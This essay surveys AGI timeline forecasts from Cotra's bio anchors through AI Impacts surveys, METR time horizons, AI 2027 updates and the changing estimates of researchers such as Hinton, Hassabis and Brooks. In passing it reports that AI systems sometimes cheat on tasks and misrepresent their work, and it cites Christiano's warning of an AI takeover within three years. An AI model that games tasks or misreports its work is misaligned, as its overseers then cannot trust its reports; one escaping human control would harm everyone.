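At one conference, after a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they tentatively named two: putting away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. The best recent result on the schemas had been between 50 and 60%. Within months one system reached 70%, still below the predicted limit but much closer to it. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence about the longer term wasn't based on a model of progress.

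The examples of Wright and Fermi have the same weakness as Russell's, because they come only from technologies that did arrive. Yudkowsky admits that "fifty years" is sometimes correct, but argues that saying it feels the same two years before an invention as fifty years before. A reader commenting under the essay explains how this could happen even to a perfectly rational forecaster. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need another 20 rolls on average, even just before the 1 comes up. No forecaster can do better if breakthroughs arrive like that, but if progress builds up visibly, the forecaster should learn something from each year's results. Another commenter, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, wrote that seeing no sign of it is weak evidence that it isn't close.

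Etzioni proposed "canaries", specific achievements that would signal that AGI was getting close. The forum discussion of his article noted that this works only if people agree on the canaries and there is ample time between them and AGI. People had at various times proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI achieved them all, but there was still no general agreement that AGI was imminent.

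That is what Yudkowsky predicted, but it is a weaker test of his claim than it looks. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people were right not to conclude that AGI was near. Yudkowsky says the main lesson was that chess is easier than people had thought. A proper test would require knowing how experts react when AGI really is a few years away.

### Three objections

If AGI hasn't arrived by 2060, nothing in Bostrom's bomb passage will have turned out false. Critics can fairly complain that no outcome would count against such a warning. Tegmark's list compares safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying if there is a non-negligible chance of a fire and isn't a mistake if the house never burns down. This is a reasonable reply, but insurers know how often houses burn, and nobody has such a record for AGI, so readers have to take "non-negligible" on trust. Bostrom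 and Tegmark could have made their warnings easier to check by answering Yudkowsky's two-year question.

The second objection is that a dateless warning doesn't help anyone set priorities. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, argued that superintelligence was taking attention from more pressing problems, such as unfair algorithms and AI's energy use. She accepted that a few brilliant people should think about it, but stressed "a few". Russell quotes Scott Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem without anyone panicking. But as Hanson noted, Russell was asking for much more than that, because he wanted people to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives.

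The critics seem mostly right to me on this point. The late forecaster's row shows that the argument can support a small research effort on almost any timeline, but rebuilding a field or putting AI ahead of climate change also requires a claim about how likely an early arrival is. Tegmark comes close to admitting this in his list when he discusses Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark writes that Ng gives priority to short-term problems because his timeline is longer. Russell's answer to Ng was that people were already spending heavily on the trip to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. That is a good argument for spending more on safety relative to the rest of AI, whatever the date, but it doesn't establish how AI compares with other problems.

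Third, readers who don't get a date may assume that the danger is distant. The AI Myths page *Superintelligence is coming soon*, which disputes the claim in its title, cites Bostrom's refusal to name a year as a sign that even he was modest about the timeline. In early 2022 Yoshua Bengio responded to headlines about AI surpassing the brain by 2029 by saying that the best researchers could not seriously make such predictions. He was countering hype, but the uncertainty that Bostrom had given as a reason to prepare now helped to reassure people. Writers can address this by saying explicitly that an unknown date might be near. Russell did so in The Daily Telegraph's *Will AI rule the world?* while promoting his book. He said that at least half a dozen significant steps remained but that the breakthrough could come "overnight", and that some "serious, prominent researchers" thought it was only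 five years away.

### After forecasts shortened

When forecasts shortened in the 2020s, Bostrom and Tegmark didn't have to withdraw their arguments for urgency, and Russell could replace his eighty-year estimate without changing the rest of his case. A warning without a date also put a scientist's reputation at less risk than a prediction did, which may have made it easier for established researchers to join in. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued *Human Compatible* partly as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about.

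Later estimates also support the advice to start early. In 2026, Ord gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI. A 20-year programme that began in 2014, when *Superintelligence* appeared, would finish in 2034, before that date, while one that began in 2026 would not finish until 2046.

The drawback was that much of the advice assumed readers would have decades to follow it. In his list, Tegmark told readers that worried people mostly expected AI to be at least decades away, which was accurate when he wrote it and misleading ten years later. Readers who remembered only that would have had little reason to plan for a shorter timeline, under which the most useful work might be quite different. Even Russell could sound detached. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), an interviewer recalls asking him in about 2021 how worried he was, and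 Russell replying that it was not a "visceral fear". By October 2025, when Tegmark spoke to The World for *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he was among the experts calling for urgent action.

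## How forecasts shortened from 2020 to 2026

In early 2020, the largest surveys gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2060. By November 2026, some well-known forecasters saw about a 50% chance of it arriving before 2028. The shift was uneven. Surveyed researchers hardly changed their answers until 2023, and in late 2025 the forecasters who had made one of the most widely read predictions of early AGI pushed their dates back.

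Forecasters have changed their view of when AGI will arrive only if their predicted date has changed. The expected wait also shortens as time passes. Someone who predicted 2050 in both 2020 and 2026 expected to wait 30 years the first time and 24 years the second.

### Cotra's estimate from computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to work out when a developer could afford to build transformative AI. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when computers would match the brain's processing power. Cotra asked about the cost of training, the process by which a neural network learns from data, which takes far more computation than running the finished network once. Her method, often called "bio anchors", has four parts:

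1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Cotra used several comparisons with biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and the highest was everything that nervous systems computed over the course of evolution. Most of the weight went to comparisons in between, based on a neural network of roughly the brain's capacity.
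2. Reduce that requirement each year as algorithms become more efficient.
3. Project how quickly the price of computation will fall.
4. Project how much a developer will be willing to spend on training one model.

Together these give the probability, for any year, that developers can afford enough computation. The median was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) described these figures as close to Cotra's overall view in 2020, though she would have given noticeably different ones on different days.

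Armstrong and Sotala had objected that better hardware leads to AI only if no new insight is needed. Cotra's model partly addresses this objection, because its huge range of possible computing requirements allows for the methods of 2020 being very inefficient. The model still mostly assumes that some affordable amount of computation would eventually be enough.

By August 2022 Cotra's median had moved to about 2040. She now gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her estimate for 2036 had risen by twenty percentage points, half of which she had previously assigned to the years between 2036 and 2050. Her estimate for 2050 had therefore risen by only ten points, much less than a ten-year shift in the median might suggest. One reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* noticed that the new figures added almost four percentage points of probability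 a year in the late 2030s but only one a year in the 2040s, and doubted that anyone could be so sure when progress would slow.

One of Cotra's three main reasons for shortening her forecast was that she lowered the bar for what AI would have to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker does. By 2022 she thought that automating most machine-learning research would be enough, since progress elsewhere would follow. This part of the shift reflects the lower bar more than new evidence about AI.

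Cotra's second reason was that she had become more hopeful about how much models could achieve through training with frequent feedback. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned by predicting the next word, so it got feedback on every word. A model that gets feedback only after a full day's work would need far more computation to learn the same amount. Her third reason was that the field had progressed surprisingly fast. She also listed reasons for later dates, including possible regulation and the enormous investment required.

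The 2022 update did not fix the model's largest error, which was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who later built a related model, came close on both spending and the price of computation, and more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But they assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the true rate makes algorithms 243 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times at the assumed rate.

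Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. In the best measurement available in 2020, the computation needed for one image-recognition task had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of about two and a half years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad ability. Her caution was reasonable but turned out to be a mistake. Even the 16-month rate, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year, would have been too slow.

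### What researchers said before and after ChatGPT

Cotra shortened her forecast before ChatGPT existed, when most machine-learning researchers did not yet agree with her. AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey between June and August 2022, two years after GPT-3. The year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving had moved only from 2061 to 2060. When AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023, that year moved to 2047. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

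| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 10% year | HLMI, 50% year | Full automation of labour, 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers moved back the year by which they saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence and the year by which they saw a 50% chance of full automation. GPT-3 came out during that period, so it seems to have had little effect on the average researcher's forecast. In 2023, both dates moved earlier.

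OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Two widely signed letters warned about AI in 2023, and governments began to discuss regulating it. Grace and colleagues describe most of this as background to their survey, but they don't report asking respondents why they had changed their minds. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the 13-year shift, though respondents may have reacted to the technology, the publicity or both.

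Changes in the sample don't explain the shift. The 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the four new venues answered similarly to the others.

Forecasts for particular tasks moved very little, which is harder to explain. The surveys asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a top-40 pop song. On average, the 50% year moved earlier by just one year, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Researchers had apparently not become much more optimistic about individual tasks, yet they expected machines to master every task 13 years sooner. Similarly, in 2016, researchers from Asia and North America roughly agreed about truck driving but disagreed by decades about HLMI. Estimates for "every task" seem to depend heavily on something other than people's views about individual tasks.

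As in 2016, forecasts varied with the format of the question. The 50% year for HLMI was 2040, 17 years away, among respondents asked for years, and 2057, 34 years away, among those asked for probabilities. The published figure of 2047 combines the two. Both groups expected a shorter wait than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so the shift was real, but its exact size depends on how AI Impacts asked the question.

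The 2023 survey also included a question like Robin Hanson's about past progress. Extrapolating the answers in a straight line gave a median wait of 19 years until a researcher's own area reached human level, whereas Hanson's conversations had implied centuries. Ten years of rapid progress probably explain some of the difference, but the result removes the main reason to think that questions about the past must produce very late dates.

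AI Impacts ran its next large survey in December 2024. It published an *FAQ* about its methods in October 2025 and the results in September 2026. By then the answers were 21 months old and predated most of the evidence that changed other forecasters' estimates in 2025 and 2026.

Forecasting websites react faster because their users can change an estimate on any day. The best known is Metaculus, which has run two AGI questions since 2020. The easier one asks for a single system that passes several tests of language, mathematics and game-playing. The harder one adds a two-hour Turing test and requires the system to assemble a model car, so forecasters must also consider robotics. The typical forecast for the harder question fell from about fifty years away in 2020 to about five by early 2025. Metaculus users moved much further than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys, though they are self-selected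 and many follow AI closely.

### Reasoning models and time horizons

In late 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers trained them partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. This gave forecasters a reason to think progress would continue even if training bigger models on more text stopped producing improvements. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looks back on a case for AGI by 2030 that he published in March 2025. That case rested on four sources of progress: training on text, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and software that lets them act as agents.

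In the same month, the evaluation group METR published a measurement that many forecasters soon adopted. METR timed how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and found the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. This horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster from 2024. The measurement is useful to forecasters because it gives them a trend to extrapolate, which opinion surveys never did.

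The extrapolation is simple, but small changes in its inputs change the result a lot. If AI needs ten more doublings to reach some target, it will take almost six years at seven months per doubling, but only a little over three years at four months.

The trend could also lead forecasters to later dates. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which roughly continued the trend, although some people had expected a jump. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculated that if time horizons doubled every 170 days, AI would need about four more years to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. Its author thought AI might start to speed up its own development substantially around then. He didn't put much trust in a four-year extrapolation, because growth in computing power would probably be slowing by then and time horizons might start to grow faster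 than exponentially.

### AI 2027 and the dates that moved back

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. Many readers took the title as a prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

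The most likely year for AGI and the median year can be several years apart. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in each of the next four years, and the rest later, the most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030.

By the end of 2025 the medians had moved later as well. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the scenario's authors, work at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. They used a new model to forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Their medians moved later mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before it could do all the coding.

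*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's first year with actual events and also suggested somewhat later dates. Events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the rapid progress described in the scenario would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo expected coding to be automated later than that pace implied, but he expected the step from there to superintelligence to take about one year instead of two.

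The medians moved earlier again within months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. They had three main reasons:

- METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and the new version showed a faster trend. Newly tested models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, stayed on it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
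- Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough for him to lower the bar. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, and now thought one-year tasks would do.
- Coding agents had become far more useful in practice. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

The second reason was a judgement about how long a task an AI system must handle before it can replace programmers, and METR's data can't settle that question. Lowering the length from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at Kokotajlo's new rate, which is perhaps a third of his shift. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research even sooner, though many other researchers expected it later.

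In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported only slightly shorter timelines. It was somewhat more confident in them because it had added evidence such as AI companies' revenue and how much AI was speeding up their work. The table shows how the forecasts of its two lead forecasters changed. The later rows use a milestone that is harder to reach.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
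|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | around the end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

By this time a single time horizon had also become a poor summary of what AI could do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that the 50% time horizon on software tasks whose results are easy to check was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be four times longer. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's. Extrapolating from METR's figures could therefore give dates that are years too late for some kinds of work and too early for others.

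### The update of November 2026

A METR estimate from early November 2026 influenced the final row of the table more than any other evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. At that rate, AI alone would compress a year of progress into about seven months.

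Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. By their calculation, AI-driven acceleration was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In April they had described events as moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that comparison covered many kinds of prediction, while the new one covered only how much AI speeds up research. Their mistake about the size of the effect was close to the assumption that had lengthened their timelines in late 2025, when they reduced the speed-up they expected from AI before it automated coding.

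All of the post's forecasters now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

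Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of reaching a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep their existing model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's effect on research relative to its general capability | July or December 2027 |
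| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

The closeness of the dates is weaker support than it looks, because at least the first two methods depend on METR's estimate of progress at one company, and another depends on that company's own figures. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. If 1.3 is right, much of the surprise that drove the update disappears. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues wrote the post quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion, and they could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong.

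Other evidence from 2026 points to similar dates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the share of research and development work that Anthropic's AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. It extrapolates from such trends to a tentative forecast that AI will handle months-long research projects by mid-2028. It also notes that AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days. If such failures persist, the last part of the work could take much longer to automate than the first, and a straight-line extrapolation would give too early a date.

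News coverage quickly moved from automated research to superintelligence. Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought it might arrive as soon as the following year.

### The range at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, forecasters had not converged on an early date. The largest gap was between the AI Futures Project and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP members were asked when AI would outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks while costing no more than five times as much as a person. Their median answer was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

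| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Level of AI | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Beats the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks | 50% year of 2050 |
| Toby Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI that could take over the world | 50% year of 2038 |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Automates all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
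| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

Different definitions can't explain the gap between the first and fourth rows. LEAP's target leaves out 10% of non-physical tasks and all physical ones, so AI that could do all white-collar work better than the top experts would almost certainly meet it, if it cost little enough. Yet the panel's forecast for this easier target is more than twenty years later. The panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and some members may have changed their minds since, but few are likely to have moved their forecasts by two decades.

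The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the *State of AI Report* each autumn and scores its predictions the following year. Of the report's ten predictions for the previous year, two came true, five partly did and three failed. Lee objects that "AGI 2027" is undefined, so it will be hard to score.

DeepMind's co-founder Legg is an exception to the general shift, having kept close to his 2009 prediction of 2028 through the years when surveys pointed to the 2060s. In November 2026, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that this was a provisional estimate. By "Minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do, which is a lower bar than outperforming experts. Most forecasters' dates moved towards his, while he mainly had less time left to wait. (Several of the people Ford interviewed in 2018 have changed their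 estimates by far more.)

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think these dates are a poor guide to when AI will change society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to general-purpose technologies that transformed the economy, such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. In November 2026, with Rishi Bommasani, they published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. It accepts that capabilities will keep improving quickly and takes the automation of AI research seriously, but argues that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and institutions change than on what the systems can do. A hospital or a court, for example, may need years to reorganise its work around a system that is already good enough.

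This is compatible with AGI in 2028. It separates the arrival of AGI from its effects, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects. Someone could agree with Legg about when machines will match people and still expect an upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution to take decades. LEAP's members seem to expect major effects before AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 the panel's median expert expected AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040, ten years before the panel's later median date for AGI.

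## How the researchers Ford interviewed changed their estimates

Eight of the 23 people Ford interviewed for *Architects of Intelligence* have since said enough publicly to show whether they changed their minds about AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis now think it may be much closer than their 2018 interviews suggested. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, who gave Ford the earliest and latest guesses, have hardly changed their estimates. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Andrew Ng dispute the methods or the definition, though LeCun also now expects AGI sooner than he did.

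| Researcher | In 2018 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10 to 100 years for a two-hour Turing test | 5 to 20 years (2023 and 2025); closer than he ever believed (2026) |
| Bengio | Refused to guess | A few years or decades (2023); about five years if one trend continues (2025) |
| Hassabis | "A long way" off; no year | Two to three years (October 2026) |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | 2029 (2024) |
| Brooks | 2200 | No robot with a six-year-old's grasp of people before 2050 (2026) |
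| LeCun | 50 or 100 years | Years, "if not a decade" (2024) |
| Marcus | Deep learning alone won't be enough | Bet against very capable AI by the end of 2027 (2024) |
| Ng | As remote a worry as overpopulation on Mars | Many decades (2024) |

### Hinton and Bengio

In 2018 Hinton expected it to be "quite a long time" before neural networks could reason as well as people. He told Ford that people should worry about nuclear war and engineered viruses, "not ultra-intelligent systems".

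In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Days later he estimated 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

Hinton based his revised estimate mainly on a comparison between digital and biological brains. Thousands of copies of one neural network can each learn from different data and then pool the results by sharing changes to their connection strengths. People have to explain things to one another, which is far slower. Hinton had given Ford most of this argument five years earlier, when he said that people can't hand over their connection strengths because no two brains are wired alike, and that very advanced AI would need communities of systems that learn from each other. He changed his mind about the date because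 language models worked so well. GPT-4 seemed to him to know far more than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain.

Hinton gave the same range of 5 to 20 years in August 2025, which moved the dates from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that in November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. The "three-year alarm bell" in that article's headline refers to a warning from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who gave that year's Hinton Lectures. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano's claim is about losing control of AI, and Hinton did not put a number of years on his own warning.

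Bengio changed his mind about both the danger of AI and when it might reach human level. In 2018 he called scenarios in which AI escapes human control "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". In early 2022 he was still dismissing headlines about AI surpassing the brain by 2029. In July 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he told a US Senate subcommittee that researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and that it might now be a few years or decades away.

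Bengio and Hinton appeared on a panel of prizewinning engineers in London in November 2025. Mindplex's *AI experts discuss AGI timeline at Future of AI Summit* (2025) reports that the panellists discussed how machines already match people in some areas. Hinton thought that within 20 years a machine would probably win any debate with a person. Bengio pointed to the growing length of the tasks AI could complete. He said that if that trend continued, AI would reach the level of an ordinary employee in about five years, but he wanted people to stay agnostic and plan for several possible futures.

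In 2018 Bengio also said that nobody had a clue when AGI would arrive. He concluded then that people should concentrate on nearer problems such as autonomous weapons and biased data, the opposite of what he concludes now. His uncertainty has therefore changed less than the range of dates he takes seriously, which now includes very early ones.

### Hassabis

Hassabis told Ford that DeepMind was a long way from several of the abilities AGI would need. For years afterwards his usual public answer was five to ten years, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese article on his change of mind. In 2026 he shortened it more than once. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) gives this sequence:

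| Date in 2026 | What he said | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| April | Very likely within five years | by 2031 |
| June | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029 to 2031 |
| October | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

Over six months, the far end of his range moved about 18 months earlier. Kanchwala warns in *'It's Soon'* that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, and that he gave longer estimates at Davos and at a summit in India in February. The outlets agree that his estimates are getting shorter, and he says he is "updating nearer and nearer."

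Hassabis's reasons are harder to find. 澎湃新闻 links the change partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and hoped to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. This is evidence that AI is useful in one science and that investors think so too, but it is weak evidence of when one system will have the full range of human mental abilities, which is how Hassabis defines AGI.

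Hassabis's estimate may also have changed less than the contrast with 2018 suggests. He has often said that he and his co-founders planned DeepMind in 2010 as a twenty-year project, which would end in 2030. If he privately believed that when he spoke to Ford, his estimate has come forward by only a year or two. He could have thought AGI was "a long way" off in terms of unsolved problems and still expected it within twelve years.

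### Kurzweil

Kurzweil repeated his estimate of 2029 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He still based it on the exponential growth of computing power per dollar, and now cited large language models as an example of what that growth made possible. He thought AI's main remaining weaknesses were in contextual memory, common sense and social interaction, and he expected more computing power and better methods to fix them.

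In an interview that summer, he called 2029 a conservative estimate, since others were predicting AGI within two years. But he acknowledged that AI might take a few years longer to match the best people at some things, such as writing an Oscar-winning screenplay. His prediction is therefore somewhat easier to satisfy than "human-level by 2029" suggests.

On Ford's list, his guess was seven years earlier than anyone else's. It now falls at the late end of Hassabis's range.

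### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to grade them every year until 1 January 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He labelled most of them "no earlier than" a given year, others "by" a given year, and some "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

In the middle of 2026, Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, decided seven more of them ahead of time.

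| Prediction | Date | Situation in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | not before 2028 | Waymo was in five major cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026 |
| A major city bans human drivers from a large area | not before 2027 | No city had considered it, except perhaps Singapore |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
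| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot carries parcels from a vehicle into a house | not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | by 2026 | Both companies had paused their flights |
| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | not before 2027 | The main organiser had no flight in 2026 |

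Six of these predictions were right and one was wrong. Brooks first describes both of his spaceflight predictions as correct, but he had expected frequent suborbital flights by 2026 and concedes later in the same piece that he was "too optimistic". Nineteen predictions remain open, all for 2030 or later.

Brooks has a good record against the hype of 2018, when some readers took offence at his pessimism about electric cars, but that record is weaker evidence that his dates are accurate. A forecast of "not before 2028" comes true if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, so a forecaster who is far too pessimistic will still score well. Brooks thinks robots able to help the elderly are "much, much further away" than 2028.

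The predictions most likely to expose too much pessimism are those where something arrived early, and there the result depends on how Brooks grades doubtful cases. He predicted no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032, even in a limited area. Many passengers would say that Waymo already offers one. Brooks still counts the prediction as open, because remote staff can give the cars instructions and gig workers come out to shut doors that passengers leave open. That is a fair description of how the service works, but he is judging his own forecast. (He was more generous about the 50 cities, where he agreed to count services with remote operators and still expected to be right.)

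In 2018, Brooks expected that no lab would demonstrate, before 2023, a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so whether he was wrong depends on how much context counts as "long-term". *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has separate sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he failed to foresee. It also adds ten-year predictions on five subjects, including large language models and humanoid robots.

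Only three of the nineteen open predictions are about machine minds. Brooks expects no AI with a continuing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048, and no robot that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. His success in predicting cars and rockets doesn't carry over easily to these three, since laws, factories and road safety slow those technologies much more than they slow software.

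Axios reported in 2018 that Brooks thought AI was only 1% of the way to human intelligence. Kurzweil could have accepted that figure and still kept his own date, using the reasoning he applied to the Human Genome Project.

### LeCun, Marcus and Ng

LeCun objects to large language models as the route to AGI. He told AFP in February 2025 that making these models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He had already made most of this argument to Ford, saying that a person learns to drive in about 15 hours without crashing because they already know how objects move and can predict what will happen if they turn the wheel. A machine learning by trial and error would have to drive off a cliff thousands of times. He added that orangutans have a great deal of common sense but no language. LeCun has since calculated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data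 through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. If most knowledge of the world comes from watching it, models won't gain that knowledge by training on more text.

Most researchers seemed to share his doubts. In an AAAI survey cited by Fortune, more than three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough. But a developer can agree and still expect AGI soon, because developers have already added other methods, such as reinforcement learning and software that lets models act. LeCun himself is an example. In 2018 he spoke of 50 or 100 years, but in October 2024 he said his alternative, systems that learn a predictive model of the world, would take years to get working, "if not a decade". He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build such systems at his own company.

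Marcus still thinks neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data and need explicit machinery for symbols and logic. Hinton told Ford that combining the two was like using an electric motor to inject petrol into an engine. Many leading systems now write and run ordinary computer code, which manipulates symbols, and in 2025 Marcus said this vindicated him. His sense of timing has held up less well, since he announced in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", a year before GPT-4.

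Marcus has made his scepticism testable by offering Elon Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that by the end of 2027 AI would not be able to do eight out of ten listed tasks, which range from following the plot of a new film to making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus could win this bet and still see AGI arrive in 2028, because several of the tasks are too hard for almost everyone.

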